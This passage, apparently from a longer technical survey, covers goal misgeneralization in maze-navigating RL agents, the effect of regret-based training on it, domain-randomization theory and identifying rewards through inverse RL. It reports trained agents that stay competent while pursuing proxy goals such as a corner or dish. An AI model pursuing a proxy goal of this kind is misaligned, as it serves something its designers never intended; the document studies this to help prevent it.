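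The three worlds are mazes on a 13-by-13 grid. In the third, the mouse needs one key for each chest and gets a reward only for opening chests. A mouse with the proxy goal values keys for their own sake, so it takes long detours when there are more keys than chests.

| World | Most training levels | Distinguishing levels | Share of distinguishing levels that domain randomization needed |
|---|---|---|---|
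| Cheese in the Corner | Cheese in the top-left corner | Cheese anywhere | About 10% |
| Cheese on a Dish | Cheese and dish in the same square | Cheese and dish placed separately | About 1% |
| Keys and Chests | 3 keys, 10 chests | 10 keys, 3 chests | About 10% |

Abdel Sadek and colleagues varied the share of distinguishing levels in training from 0.001 percent to 10 percent, with 0 and 100 percent as baselines. They trained each policy for 200 million steps, or 400 million in Keys and Chests, then tested it only on distinguishing levels. When the share of distinguishing levels was below the value in the last column, policies trained with domain randomization did poorly on the intended goal. These policies still did well in ordinary levels, and in distinguishing levels they reliably reached the corner or the dish, so they were still skilled but pursued the wrong goal. Langosco and colleagues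 had earlier found that 2 percent was enough in CoinRun.

These failures occur even when training includes many distinguishing cases. At the settings used for Cheese in the Corner, domain randomization draws roughly 1.6 million mazes, so if 1 percent of them distinguish the two goals, training includes about 16,000 such mazes. A learner that discards contradicted goals can rule out the pure corner goal after one well-chosen maze, but a network trained on average return still pursued that goal after thousands.

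The exact thresholds depend on details that the theorems leave out, such as how the input is encoded. In Cheese on a Dish, the network's input encodes the dish's position six times and the cheese's position once. When Abdel Sadek and colleagues encoded each position once, even networks trained with domain randomization were fairly robust when cases separating the two goals were rare. These networks became more prone to chase the dish as the researchers added copies of its position, because the copies made the proxy more conspicuous and so strengthened the inductive bias towards it.

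The regret-based methods needed fewer distinguishing levels. With a 1 percent share of these levels in Cheese in the Corner, every version of PLR and ACCEL learned to fetch the cheese, and some did so at lower shares. ACCEL with exact regret performed best, remaining robust in all three worlds at every positive share tested, down to one level in 100,000. A graph algorithm computed exact regret from the shortest paths in each maze. PLR with estimated regret was the least robust of the four combinations overall.

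In nearly all cases, the adversary chose distinguishing levels more often than the training distribution supplied them, which is the mechanism the theory calls for. But it still chose them less often as they became rarer in training, and most combinations failed once the levels were rare enough. When Abdel Sadek and colleagues put the cheese in 122 different squares of one maze, some trained policies fetched it from most squares but not from others, roughly as the calculation with two fifths of the levels would allow.

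In the main experiments, ACCEL could not turn an ordinary level into a distinguishing one. In a further test, ACCEL could move the cheese to a random square, and the agent learned the intended goal even when the training distribution contained no distinguishing levels. For this to work, the designer must make the cheese's position adjustable but need not suspect that the corner is a proxy.

The regret-based methods took about twice as long to run as domain randomization, because they also play levels just to estimate regret. To test whether more training would close the gap, Abdel Sadek and colleagues ran domain randomization in Cheese on a Dish for 1.5 billion steps. With one distinguishing level in 1,000, the policy gradually stopped pursuing the dish, as expected if longer training lowers ε. When distinguishing levels were rarer, the gains tailed off, and the result was still worse than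 most regret-based methods achieved in 200 million steps. Extra computation therefore doesn't explain the difference, at least in this environment.

They also ran PLR and ACCEL with an adversary that minimized return. In Cheese in the Corner, unsolvable mazes made up about 80 percent of the stored levels for most training distributions, compared with about 18 percent of the mazes from the ordinary level generator. The resulting policies failed even with the cheese in its usual corner. Abdel Sadek and colleagues suspect that the mouse received rewards too rarely to learn from them.

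### When the best return is unknown

Calculating exact regret requires knowing the best possible return in every level, which a designer can compute for a small maze but seldom for anything realistic. The practical version in these experiments estimates regret as the highest return any earlier attempt achieved in a level minus the current policy's average return there. This estimate worked reasonably well in the two cheese worlds but failed in Keys and Chests, where ACCEL with estimated regret did worse than plain domain randomization.

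This is probably because distinguishing levels in Keys and Chests have few chests, so a policy rarely gets a high return in them by chance. The highest recorded return then stays well below the best possible one, and the estimate makes a poor policy look close to optimal. So the adversary favours other levels, and ACCEL fills its store with edited copies of them.

Other common estimates of regret have related faults. *TRACED* (2025) describes the two standard estimates. Positive value loss averages the amounts by which the agent does better than its own predictions, while maximum Monte Carlo uses the highest return so far, much like the estimate above. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes positive value loss as significantly biased, because the agent's predictions depend on its current policy, which may be poor. The paper also calls misestimated regret a fundamental challenge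 for the field, since it can lead the adversary towards levels where the agent does badly only because of randomness.

A method called FARR instead trains a separate policy to find the best return in each level. This takes a lot of computation when each policy needs many training steps, as *Solving Parameter-Robust Avoid Problems with Unknown Feasibility using Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out.

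Mead, Lacerda and colleagues (2026) studied a closely related problem in *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation*. Their mazes contain a key and a locked door. In most random mazes the agent can ignore both and walk to the target, but in a few the door blocks the only route. Unlike the mice above, the agent in these rare mazes lacks a skill rather than the right goal, but in both cases the adversary has to find a rare kind of level where the policy performs poorly. Positive value loss tends to miss such levels because it is high where the agent does better than expected, and on hard levels the agent usually does worse. Maximum Monte Carlo misses them unless the agent has done well on at least one attempt.

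Their own estimate uses changes in the agent's expected return during a single attempt. Suppose the agent expects a return of 0.5 at the start of a maze, then happens to reach a square where it expects 0.8, after allowing for the discount. If the maze involves no chance and these expectations are accurate, a policy that repeated the same steps would earn at least 0.8. The regret at the start is therefore at least 0.3, even if the agent then does badly. In practice, the expectations come from a trained network and may be too high, so the estimate is no longer a guaranteed lower bound.

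In 13-by-13 mazes with keys, PLR did extremely poorly with either standard estimate, but with the new one it outperformed all the existing methods in the comparison. A program that builds each maze while the agent explores it did better still. Its advantage grew at 17 by 17 and 21 by 21, sizes at which randomly drawn mazes seldom require the key. Training with it took about four times as long as with PLR or ACCEL.

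Mead and colleagues did not test the new estimate on proxy goals, so it is unclear how well it would deal with them. To keep unsolvable mazes out of training, they give a score of zero to any maze that the agent has never solved. A mouse that always ignored cheese outside the corner would never solve a distinguishing maze, so this rule would discard the mazes the mouse needs. The estimate based on the highest earlier return has the same weakness, since that return would also be zero. That estimate's success in the cheese worlds presumably relied on mice that sometimes reached the cheese, by accident or early in training.

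### Whether training reaches the guarantee

Even when regret is computed exactly, training may not reach a policy to which the second theorem applies. Monette, Letcher and colleagues (2025) point out in *An Optimisation Framework for Unsupervised Environment Design* that PAIRED's original guarantees hold only at an equilibrium, where neither the policy nor the adversary can gain by changing alone. They consider training unlikely to settle at one when both are neural networks.

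The convergence proof replaces the network that generates levels with a simpler adversary, a list of probabilities with one for each level in a fixed, finite set. A bonus for spreading out these probabilities keeps the adversary from concentrating on a single level, and the adversary learns much faster than the policy. Under further assumptions about the policy network, training provably comes close to a point where neither side can improve noticeably by making a small adjustment.

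That is weaker than the second theorem needs. At such a point the policy is only locally optimal, and its worst-case regret could be far above the lowest achievable, so the result does not bound ε. The result also covers only the levels in the fixed set. Monette and colleagues relaxed some of the assumptions in their experiments because performance was better without them. Their method outperformed earlier ones in two of three environments.

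Abdel Sadek and colleagues expect regret-based training to become more effective as AI systems improve, because a more capable system would also make a more capable adversary. Their results with exact regret fit this expectation, since ACCEL's ability to edit levels made it more robust than PLR. But with estimated regret in Keys and Chests, ACCEL was less robust than PLR, and its more flexible adversary moved further from the levels that separate the two goals.

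## What does randomizing the dynamics guarantee?

Domain randomization comes from robotics, where its usual purpose is to help a policy trained in simulation work on a real machine. Tobin, Fong and colleagues (2017), in *Domain Randomization for Transferring Deep Neural Networks*, trained an object detector only on simulated images with random, unrealistic textures, hoping that the real world would look like one more variation. The detector located real objects to within 1.5 cm. Later work also randomized the physics. The maze-exploring legged robot in *Remember Where You Walk* (2026), for example, trains under varying mass, friction, gravity, motor strength and action delays. Theorists can bound how well a policy trained this way performs in the real world. These bounds take the reward as given, so they address how to act under unknown dynamics but don't determine which goal the policy pursues.

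### A simulator drawn in secret

*Understanding Domain Randomization for Sim-to-real Transfer* (Chen, Hu et al., 2021) models the simulator as a set of *M* Markov decision processes (MDPs) with the same states, actions, reward function and starting state, but different dynamics. Each episode lasts *H* steps and takes place in one MDP, chosen uniformly at random. The policy sees the state at every step but is never told which MDP it is in. Domain randomization means finding the policy with the highest average return across the MDPs. The real world is assumed to be one of the *M* MDPs, but nobody knows which. The sim-to-real gap is the policy's regret in the real world, which is the best possible return there minus the return the policy gets.

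The best policy in this model generally needs memory. Suppose a mouse stands at a junction with a crumb of cheese on its left and nothing on its right. In simulator A, command 1 moves it left and command 2 moves it right. In simulator B, the commands do the opposite. Each step consists of one move and the return to the junction, where a new crumb is waiting. An episode has 100 steps, and each move to the left earns one point.

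A memoryless policy, which looks only at the current state, faces the same junction every time. If it gives command 1 with probability *q*, it earns 100*q* points in A and 100(1 − *q*) in B, so it averages 50 for any *q*. A policy with memory can guess on the first step, see which way the mouse moved, and give the correct command on the other 99. It averages 99.5 points, because the guess is right half the time. It doesn't need to see its score, since it can tell from the mouse's position what the command did.

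Many practical systems therefore use recurrent networks, which carry information from one step to the next. Chen, Hu and colleagues argue that a policy needs randomization to train on all of the simulators and memory to tell them apart.

### How large the gap can be

The proof of the bounds starts from an averaging argument. Suppose some policy loses at most *C* in each of the *M* simulators. The policy with the best average return must then have an average loss of at most *C*, so its losses add up to at most *MC*. None of these losses can be negative, so its loss in the real world is at most *MC*.

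It remains to construct a policy with a small *C*. Chen, Hu and colleagues first assume that any two simulators differ noticeably somewhere. For each pair there must be a state and an action for which the probabilities of the next state differ by at least δ, adding up the absolute differences. They also assume that in every simulator some policy can get from any state to any other within *D* steps on average. The constructed policy travels to the places where the simulators differ, tries the telling action repeatedly, and discards simulators that fit the results badly. Once it has found the right one, it acts optimally for the rest of the episode. With *S* states, the resulting bound on the gap is of order

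*D* *M*³ log(*MH*) log²(*SMH*/δ) / δ⁴.

Halving δ makes this at least 16 times larger, but lengthening the episode adds little to it, so the loss per step approaches zero as episodes get longer. *Statistical Guarantees for Offline Domain Randomization* (Fickinger, Bendahi and Russell, 2025) later tightened the logarithmic factors.

If two simulators can be arbitrarily similar, a policy may never identify which one it is in, though confusing them also loses little reward. The bound then becomes *D*√(*M*³*H* log(*MH*)). Chen, Hu and colleagues prove that for some sets of simulators no policy can avoid a gap of order √(*DMH*), so the bound's growth with *H* is about right, but it may grow faster with *M* than necessary. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the upper bound is smaller than *H*, the largest possible loss, only when *H* exceeds *D*²*M*³, which is at least a billion steps with a thousand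 simulators. The theorem therefore guarantees a small loss per step over very long episodes, but almost nothing for a robot whose episodes last a few minutes.

The assumption about travelling between states excludes mistakes that can't be undone. Suppose the mouse must choose one of *M* doors, and all but one lead to an empty room where it is locked in for the rest of the episode. If each simulator has a different good door and nothing reveals it beforehand, the mouse picks the right one with probability 1/*M*. As with the two mazes that look identical at a fork, memory doesn't help because the mouse gets no second choice.

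Friction varies continuously, so a realistic simulator has infinitely many settings. The bound then replaces 1/*M* with the probability of drawing a simulator close to the real world, and it weakens as that probability falls. Chen, Hu and colleagues show that the danger is real with an example in which the simulators differ in their payoffs, and which has 405 simulators when *H* = 100. One action always earns 0.5 points. Another earns less than 0.25 in 404 of the simulators and 1 in the last. Trying the second action even once loses more than 101 points in total across the 404 simulators and can gain at most 50 in the last. The policy with the best average therefore never tries it, and loses half of the possible return if the last simulator is the real one. Rare distinguishing levels caused the same problem for training on average return. *SPiDR* (2025) points out a similar problem with safety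 limits: meeting a limit on average over the simulators doesn't guarantee meeting it in the real system.

Fitting the randomization to recorded data can put more weight on realistic simulators. Fickinger and colleagues choose the distribution of physical parameters that makes a log of real transitions most likely. Under smoothness and coverage assumptions, this distribution concentrates on the true parameters as the log grows. But if no state or action in the log reveals a parameter, every value of it that fits the log remains possible. For example, a robot that has never walked on ice has no data on how slippery ice is. The parameter values that remain possible are the counterpart, for dynamics, of the consistent set of goals.

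### Finding the policy

These bounds describe the best policy with memory and assume that training has found it, which can be very hard. *Near-Optimal Learning and Planning in Separated Latent MDPs* (Chen, Daskalakis and colleagues, 2024) notes that a learner that gets a new hidden simulator in each episode may need a number of episodes exponential in *M*. Even if the learner knows all the simulators, computing the best policy is intractable in the worst case.

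The results are better when every pair of simulators differs at every state and action by at least δ in total variation distance (half the sum of absolute differences). Efficient learning is then possible if episodes are somewhat longer than log(*M*/ε)/δ² steps, where *M* is the number of simulators and ε is the permitted shortfall from the best return. It is in general impossible if episodes are much shorter. This threshold is roughly the number of steps a policy needs to recognise its simulator with an error probability of ε. Ignoring constants, a thousand simulators and an ε of 0.01 give about 46 steps if δ is 0.5 and about 1,150 if δ is 0.1. If the simulators differed only in friction, with a thousand closely spaced values, δ would be much smaller and episodes would have to be much longer.

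Besides memory, the number of queries needed can be an obstacle. *When Is Generalizable Reinforcement Learning Tractable?* (Malik, Li and Ravikumar, 2021) considers environments so similar that one policy is optimal from the starting state in all of them. If rewards and transition probabilities differ between environments by much less than 1/*H*, the differences add up to very little over an episode, so a solution to one environment nearly solves the rest. But if either differs by an amount of order 1/*H*, finding a policy whose return is within 1/4 of the best linear policy's, on a scale from 0 to 1, can take exponentially many queries. With two actions, 50 steps and a sufficiently rich description of the states, it can take on the order of 2⁵⁰ queries, or about 10¹⁵. This holds even though each environment is easy to solve by itself and the learner may start from any state. In the proof,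 the one path that is good in every environment is hidden among exponentially many others.

Malik and colleagues avoid this result by requiring a single policy to be nearly optimal from every state in every environment. A simple algorithm can then build the policy one step at a time, choosing the action with the highest value averaged over sampled environments. Without that requirement, an action might have a high value in every environment only if the agent continues differently in each one. However, their proof covers only environments that have the same deterministic dynamics and differ in their rewards, so it does not apply to randomized friction.

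Physical parameters are probably easier to handle than these worst cases, since a small change in friction usually has a small and regular effect. *Zero-Shot Context Generalization in Reinforcement Learning from Few Training Contexts* (2025) approximates the dynamics and rewards near a training setting as linear, then generates training data for nearby settings that the simulator never ran. The strongest guarantees are for linear systems with quadratic costs, a standard model in control engineering. *Domain Randomization is Sample Efficient for Linear Quadratic Control* (Fujinami, Lee and colleagues, 2025) proves that with a well-chosen distribution, the excess cost falls at the best possible rate as data accumulate. With little data, robust control does better because it can stabilize a system whose parameters are only roughly known. *Policy Iteration for Domain Randomized Linear Quadratic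 Systems* (2026) gives an algorithm that lowers the average cost at each iteration while keeping the systems stable, but its controller reacts only to the current state, so it can't adapt as the mouse with memory does.

### When the levels run out

Chen, Hu and colleagues give the learner access to every simulator. A designer usually has a limited number of training levels, which creates a hidden draw of the environment even if the policy can see the whole state. In *Why Generalization in RL is Difficult*, Ghosh, Rahme and colleagues (2021) assign each possible environment a prior probability and update it using the training levels. Several environments usually remain possible. If the prior is right, a policy's expected return at test time equals its average return when one of these environments is drawn according to the updated probabilities and the policy isn't told which. They call this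 an epistemic POMDP, a partially observable Markov decision process in which the hidden part is whatever the learner doesn't yet know about the environment.

They illustrate it with a game in which an agent must name the item of clothing in a picture. Each wrong guess loses a point, and the agent keeps guessing until it is right or has guessed 20 times. After training on 10,000 pictures, a standard agent repeated the same wrong answer on new pictures, because its first answer had always been right in training. Suppose that, given the evidence, a picture has a 0.9 probability of showing a shirt and a 0.1 probability of showing a coat. An agent that always says "shirt" makes two wrong guesses on average. An agent that remembers its mistake and switches to "coat" averages 0.1. The best agent without memory guesses "shirt" and "coat" at random in a ratio of three to one, the ratio of the square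 roots of their probabilities, and averages about 0.6.

The best policy under this uncertainty can be suboptimal in every possible environment. In another of their examples, one action earns 1 point in environment A and −2 in B, a second action does the reverse, and staying put earns 0. If A and B are equally likely, the best memoryless policy always stays put, although it is optimal in neither environment.

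Ghosh and colleagues also tested a practical approximation. They trained four policies on overlapping random samples drawn from 200 levels and penalized each one for differing from their combined policy. On new levels, the combined policy clearly outperformed PPO, a standard training method, in three of four video games and matched it in the fourth. With only 50 maze levels, PPO's return on new mazes fell during training to below that of the untrained policy, while their method avoided this decline.

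### A thousand floors and one corner

Memory helps with hidden dynamics because an agent can observe the effects of its actions. A mouse that gives command 1 and moves right learns something about its simulator. But when it reaches an empty corner, it learns nothing about whether the designer wanted it there, unless it still receives rewards after training. An epistemic POMDP can represent uncertainty about whether the goal is the cheese or the corner, because its environments may differ in their rewards. Without a reward signal, though, the mouse can only hedge between the two goals, however much experience it gains.

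Suppose the cheese is always in the top-left corner and the mouse trains on a thousand floors, from sandpaper to wet ice. Friction determines how often a step slips and leaves the mouse where it was. On every floor, the only rewarded transition is the one into the corner, and it earns the same reward whether the goal is the cheese or the corner. Every policy, with or without memory, therefore has the same return and the same regret under both goals on every floor. Neither average return nor minimax regret can distinguish the two goals, however many floors are added. Training may well produce a mouse that can cross unfamiliar kinds of ice but still runs to the corner when the cheese is elsewhere.

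The same holds for any two goals that give equal rewards on every transition that can occur in training. Changing the dynamics can distinguish two goals only if their rewards differ on some transition that training makes possible, as when Amin and Singh rearranged the walls and revealed a second rewarded square. *On Globally Optimal Stochastic Policy Gradient Methods for Domain Randomized LQR Synthesis* (2026) lists masses, geometries, textures and lighting as parameters that robotics researchers typically vary, but varying these need not create such a difference. A simulator that also moves the target can distinguish the goals, but it does so by moving the target rather than by varying these parameters.

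Once the cheese has moved, friction can tighten the limit on how much a mouse that walks to the cheese could value the corner. In the earlier open grid, where the cheese was 18 squares farther away than the corner, that limit was about 15 percent of the value of the cheese. If half of all steps slip, each extra square multiplies the value of the cheese by about 0.82 instead of 0.9. Over 18 extra squares, the combined factor is about 0.027, so a mouse that still walks to the cheese values the corner less than 3 percent as much.

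## Can behaviour in two environments reveal the reward?

Combining environments can tighten the limits on how much a mouse might value the corner. Under the right conditions, an observer can even work out an expert's whole reward function, apart from an added constant, by watching it in only two environments. The expert's choices must be random in a particular way.

### An expert with informative mistakes

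Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, study an entropy-regularized expert. At each step this expert gets its ordinary reward *r*(*s*, *a*), which depends on the state and the action, plus a bonus of λ times the entropy of its policy in that state. The entropy is −Σ π(*a*|*s*) log π(*a*|*s*), which is zero if the expert always takes the same action and highest if it takes all actions equally often. The best policy is then

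π(*a*|*s*) = exp((Q(*s*, *a*) − V(*s*))/λ),

where Q(*s*, *a*) is the value of taking action *a* and behaving optimally afterwards, and V(*s*) is the value of the state, both including future bonuses. The expert takes better actions more often but never rules any action out. If one action is worse than another by λ, the expert takes it about 2.7 times less often. As λ approaches zero, the expert approaches the exactly optimal one that Amin and Singh assume.

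This randomness lets an observer who knows λ recover the scale of the reward, which Amin and Singh's observer cannot do. An exactly optimal mouse heads for the cheese whether the cheese is worth 1 or 100, but an entropy-regularized mouse makes fewer wrong turns as the cheese becomes more valuable. An observer who doesn't know λ can recover only the ratio of the reward to λ.

The expert tries every action, so if it can get from any state to any other, the observer can estimate both the policy and the dynamics by counting. The theorems below assume the observer knows both exactly.

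### Why one environment is not enough

Q(*s*, *a*) is the immediate reward plus the discounted expected value of the next state. Substituting this into the policy formula and solving for the reward gives

*r*(*s*, *a*) = λ log π(*a*|*s*) + *v*(*s*) − γ Σ T(*s*′|*s*, *a*) *v*(*s*′),

where T(*s*′|*s*, *a*) is the probability that action *a* leads from *s* to *s*′, the sum runs over next states, and *v* is the value function. Cao and colleagues prove that the observer can put any numbers at all into *v*. Each choice gives exactly one reward for which the observed policy is optimal and *v* is the value function.

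With |S| states, the reward therefore has |S| degrees of freedom left. Counting unknowns gives the same answer. In an environment with 18 states and 5 actions, the reward consists of 90 numbers, but the policy supplies only 72 independent ones because the five probabilities in each state add up to 1. That leaves 18 undetermined, one for each state. The expert's choices depend on both immediate reward and expected future reward, and behaviour in one environment does not separate the two.

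Now take two rewards that fit the same policy and subtract one formula from the other. The term with the policy cancels, and the difference is

*w*(*s*) − γ Σ T(*s*′|*s*, *a*) *w*(*s*′),

where *w* is the difference between the two value functions. Adding such a term to a reward is called potential shaping, which Ng and colleagues introduced in 1999. It pays the mouse *w*(*s*) for acting in a state and charges it the discounted expected *w* of the next one. A step later the mouse receives *w* for that next state, which on average cancels the charge once discounted. Over a whole run, only the *w* of the starting state remains. Since that amount is the same for every policy, the shaping doesn't affect which policy is best.

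### A reward that fits one environment and fails in another

The cancellation works only for the dynamics and discount factor used to calculate the shaping term. Suppose a mouse lives in two rooms, with cheese in room 0. It gets a reward of 1 for every step that starts in room 0. In environment A, command 0 takes the mouse to room 0 and command 1 takes it to room 1. In environment B, command 0 leaves it where it is and command 1 moves it to the other room. The shaped reward in the table uses the dynamics of A, with γ = 0.9, and *w* = 0 for room 0 and 10 for room 1.

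| Room | Command | Next room in A | Next room in B | True reward | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | −8 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 10 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

In A, the shaping subtracts 9 from the mouse's reward when it leaves the cheese for room 1 and adds 10 when it returns on the next step. Discounting reduces that 10 to 9, so the two cancel and both rewards produce the same behaviour. In B, the command that returns the mouse to the cheese in A keeps it in room 1 and earns it 10 at every step. A mouse that maximizes the shaped reward in B therefore moves to room 1, which is empty, and stays there for a return of 82, compared with 10 for staying with the cheese.

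Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, prove that such failures are possible however slightly the dynamics or the discount factor changes. They measure the distance between two rewards in the new environment on a scale from 0 to 1, where rewards at distance 1 rank all policies in opposite orders. For any observed policy, some pairs of rewards that fit it are arbitrarily close to distance 1. For a new discount factor, this requires only that the action affects the next state in at least one state.

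Their proof for new dynamics relies on rewards that may also depend on where an action leads, but the two-room example shows that a reward can fail to transfer even without that dependence. These are worst cases, and an algorithm biased towards simple rewards may happen to pick one that transfers well.

### When two experts are enough

A second expert with the same reward but different dynamics or a different discount factor allows another set of shaping terms. A change to the reward escapes notice only if it belongs to both sets, which means that some functions *w* and *u* satisfy

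*w*(*s*) − γ₁ Σ T₁(*s*′|*s*, *a*) *w*(*s*′) = *u*(*s*) − γ₂ Σ T₂(*s*′|*s*, *a*) *u*(*s*′)

for every state and action. Cao and colleagues call a pair of decision problems value-distinguishing if this is possible only when at least one of *w* and *u* is constant. They prove that two experts in such a pair determine their common reward up to an added constant, unless no reward fits both. In that case the observer learns that one of the assumptions is wrong. The experts may have different rewards, for example.

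It is hard to tell from the definition whether a pair is value-distinguishing. Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022) give a way to calculate it in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. For each action *a*, they write the matrices I − γ₁T₁ₐ and I − γ₂T₂ₐ side by side, where T₁ₐ and T₂ₐ are the tables of transition probabilities in the two environments. They then stack the resulting strips for all actions. Two experts determine the reward up to a constant if and only if the rank of this stacked matrix, its number of linearly independent columns, is 2|S| − 1.

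The left half of the matrix has |S| columns, whose linear combinations are the shaping terms of the first environment. These columns are linearly independent because different functions *w* give different shaping terms. The right half has |S| independent columns that generate the shaping terms of the second environment in the same way. The matrix's rank is therefore 2|S| minus the dimension of the overlap between the two sets of shaping terms. The overlap always includes the constants, since setting *w* to *c*/(1 − γ) gives the constant shaping term *c* in any environment. So the rank is at most 2|S| − 1, and it reaches that value when the overlap contains only constants.

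The condition applies only if the reward depends on just the state and action. If the reward can also depend on the next state, adding *w*(*s*) − γ*w*(*s*′) to the reward of each transition leaves optimal behaviour unchanged under all dynamics, as Ng and colleagues proved. Behaviour in any number of environments with the same discount factor then cannot reveal *w*, but this ambiguity is harmless as long as the discount factor stays the same.

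### Two rooms, solved

For environments A and B, *w* takes the values *w*₀ and *w*₁ in the two rooms, and *u* takes the values *u*₀ and *u*₁. Each combination of room and command gives one equation.

| Room | Command | Shaping term in A = shaping term in B | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | *w*₀ − γ*w*₀ = *u*₀ − γ*u*₀ | *w*₀ = *u*₀ |
| 0 | 1 | *w*₀ − γ*w*₁ = *u*₀ − γ*u*₁ | *w*₁ = *u*₁ |
| 1 | 0 | *w*₁ − γ*w*₀ = *u*₁ − γ*u*₁ | *w*₀ = *w*₁ |
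| 1 | 1 | *w*₁ − γ*w*₁ = *u*₁ − γ*u*₀ | *w*₀ = *w*₁ |

All four numbers must be equal, so the only solutions are constants. The overlap is therefore one-dimensional, and the stacked matrix, which has four columns, has the required rank of 4 − 1 = 3.

The third equation also reveals the mouse's preference between the rooms. In room 1, command 0 takes the mouse to the cheese in environment A but leaves it where it is in environment B. The immediate reward is the same in both, so if the mouse gives the command more often in A, room 0 must be worth more to it than room 1.

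With λ = 1 and the true reward in the table, the mouse chooses the command that takes it to the cheese, or keeps it there, 71 percent of the time. In room 1, it therefore gives command 0 with probability 0.71 in A and 0.29 in B. The logarithm of their ratio is 0.9, and this must equal γ(*v*₀ − *v*₁), so room 0 is worth exactly 1 more than room 1. Substituting this into the reward formula gives a reward that is 1 higher in room 0 than in room 1 for either command, which matches the true reward. The fourth equation gives the same difference. If it didn't, no single reward would explain both policies.

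Two environments can differ and still not reveal the full reward. Suppose conveyor belts carry the mouse between the rooms whatever command it gives, always in one environment and half the time in the other. A shaping term then takes the same value for both commands. In either environment, a suitable *w* produces any pair of values for the two rooms, so the overlap contains every reward that depends only on the room. The rank is 2 rather than 3. The observer can learn which command the mouse prefers in each room, but nothing about which room it prefers to be in. Rolland and colleagues prove that even one variable the expert cannot influence, such as the weather, rules out full identification.

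However, one environment with conveyor belts is useful when paired with A. In A, the shaping term is *w*(*s*) − γ*w*(*a*), which depends on the command unless *w* is constant. The overlap then contains only constants, and the rank is 3. The mouse's behaviour on the belts reveals how much it likes giving each command for its own sake, and its behaviour in A reveals how much it likes what follows.

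### Adding a third expert

Three experts determine the reward if the three sets of shaping terms have only constants in common. Rolland and colleagues express this condition by requiring a larger matrix to have rank 3|S| − 1. One group of strips in the matrix compares the first environment with the second, another compares the first with the third, and zeros fill the unused columns.

A third expert can help even if no two are enough. Suppose a mouse lives in three rooms, numbered 0 to 2, and each of three commands normally takes it to the room with the same number. But command 0 in room 1 leads to room 0 in the first environment, room 1 in the second and room 2 in the third. Comparing the first two environments reveals the difference in value between rooms 0 and 1 but not the value of room 2, so the rank is 4 instead of 5. Every other pair also leaves one room undetermined. Together, the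 three environments relate the values of all three rooms, giving the required rank of 8.

An observer who only wants to predict or produce good behaviour in a third environment may not need the whole reward. Rolland and colleagues prove that every reward that fits the first two experts leads to an optimal policy in the third environment if and only if every shaping term shared by the first two environments is also a shaping term in the third. In that case, watching an expert in the third environment would add no information about the reward.

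### Changing only the discount factor

The two experts can even act in the same environment if one is more patient than the other. Rolland and colleagues prove that the behaviour of two experts with different discount factors determines the reward up to a constant if and only if the stacked differences between one action's transition table and those of all the others have rank |S| − 1. This means that, for any non-constant function of the next state, the expert's action affects the expected value in at least one state. Environments A and B both meet this condition, so an observer could learn the reward in either of them from a patient mouse and an impatient one.

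In one of their examples, with three states and two actions, the action never changes the probability of moving to the third state. Two discount factors give a rank of 4 instead of 5, and some rewards that fit both experts would lead to suboptimal behaviour with another discount factor. With three different discount factors, their calculation implies a rank of 8, which is enough to determine the reward.

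If the outcome of every action is certain, the observer can check the condition by linking any two states that the mouse can reach in one step from the same state. The condition holds exactly when these links connect all the states, which follows from a result that Cao and colleagues prove for rewards that depend only on the state. The condition can fail on a chequered board where every step takes the mouse to a square of the other colour. The mouse is on a white square every second step whatever it does, so its behaviour can't reveal a bonus for white squares. In an ordinary maze, the mouse can stay where it is by walking into a wall, and this links the two colours.

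Changing how slippery the floor is has the same effect on the possible shaping terms as changing the discount factor. If each step slips with probability *p* and leaves the mouse where it was, the possible shaping terms are the same as on a floor without slipping and with a discount factor of γ(1 − *p*)/(1 − γ*p*). The mouse's behaviour on two floors that differ only in how often steps slip can therefore determine the reward for every square and attempted step, if the maze is connected and has a wall to walk into.

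This is consistent with the earlier example of the thousand floors. While the cheese stays in the corner, the two goals are the same function on every state the observer sees, so recovering that function doesn't show where the mouse would go if someone moved the cheese.

### When the observer knows the relevant features

The reward is easier to identify if the observer knows that it is a weighted sum of *d* given, linearly independent features and only the weights are unknown. A shaping term then goes unnoticed only if it is also a weighted sum of these features. Rolland and colleagues add the features to the stacked matrix as columns. The required rank is 2|S| + *d* − 1 if some weighted sum of the features is a nonzero constant. Otherwise, the required rank is 2|S| + *d*, and meeting it lets the observer recover the reward exactly, with no unknown constant.

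They tested this on a standard model of a firm's investment decisions, with 400 states. The two environments differed in how strongly the firm's productivity fluctuated. Because the firm cannot influence its productivity, the rank was only 552, below the 799 needed to identify an arbitrary reward. The true reward was a weighted sum of sales, remaining capital and investment. With these three known quantities as features, the rank was 803, the required 2 × 400 + 3, and the program recovered all three weights.

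Even one environment can be enough if the observer knows the reward depends only on the state. In environment A, every shaping term that isn't constant depends on the command, so the observer can rule them all out. Cao and colleagues give the general condition, which is the same as the one for changing only the discount factor.

Skalse and Abate caution that such restrictions help only if the true reward has the assumed form. If the observer's list of features included the cheese but not the corner, the observer could not learn that the mouse values the corner. At best, they would find that no combination of the listed features explains the behaviour.

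### Numerical checks

Cao and colleagues tested the theory on a randomly generated problem with 10 states and 5 actions. They first fitted a reward to a single expert with a discount factor of 0.95, starting from six random guesses. The fitted rewards reproduced the expert's policy almost perfectly but differed from the true reward. When they added a second expert with a discount factor of 0.25, the fitted rewards consistently matched the true one up to a constant, apart from small numerical errors.

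Rolland and colleagues calculated the rank for randomly generated dynamics with 18 states and 5 actions. It was 35, the required 2 × 18 − 1, for all 100 random seeds. This mostly confirms the algebra, because random dynamics rarely have the regularities that lower the rank, such as actions that don't affect the next state.

A grid world with 100 squares is a better test because its dynamics have more structure. With probability α, the agent moves to a random neighbouring square instead of the one it chose. The reward depended on the square and included a penalty of 30 for moving right, 20 for moving down and 10 for moving left. When α was 0.4 in one environment and 0.2 in the other, with a discount factor of 0.9 in both, the rank condition held and the program recovered the reward up to a constant. It did the same when the environments differed only in their discount factor. The program had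 the exact policies and dynamics in both cases, but small errors in estimated dynamics can change the rank.

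## How different must the environments be when data are limited?

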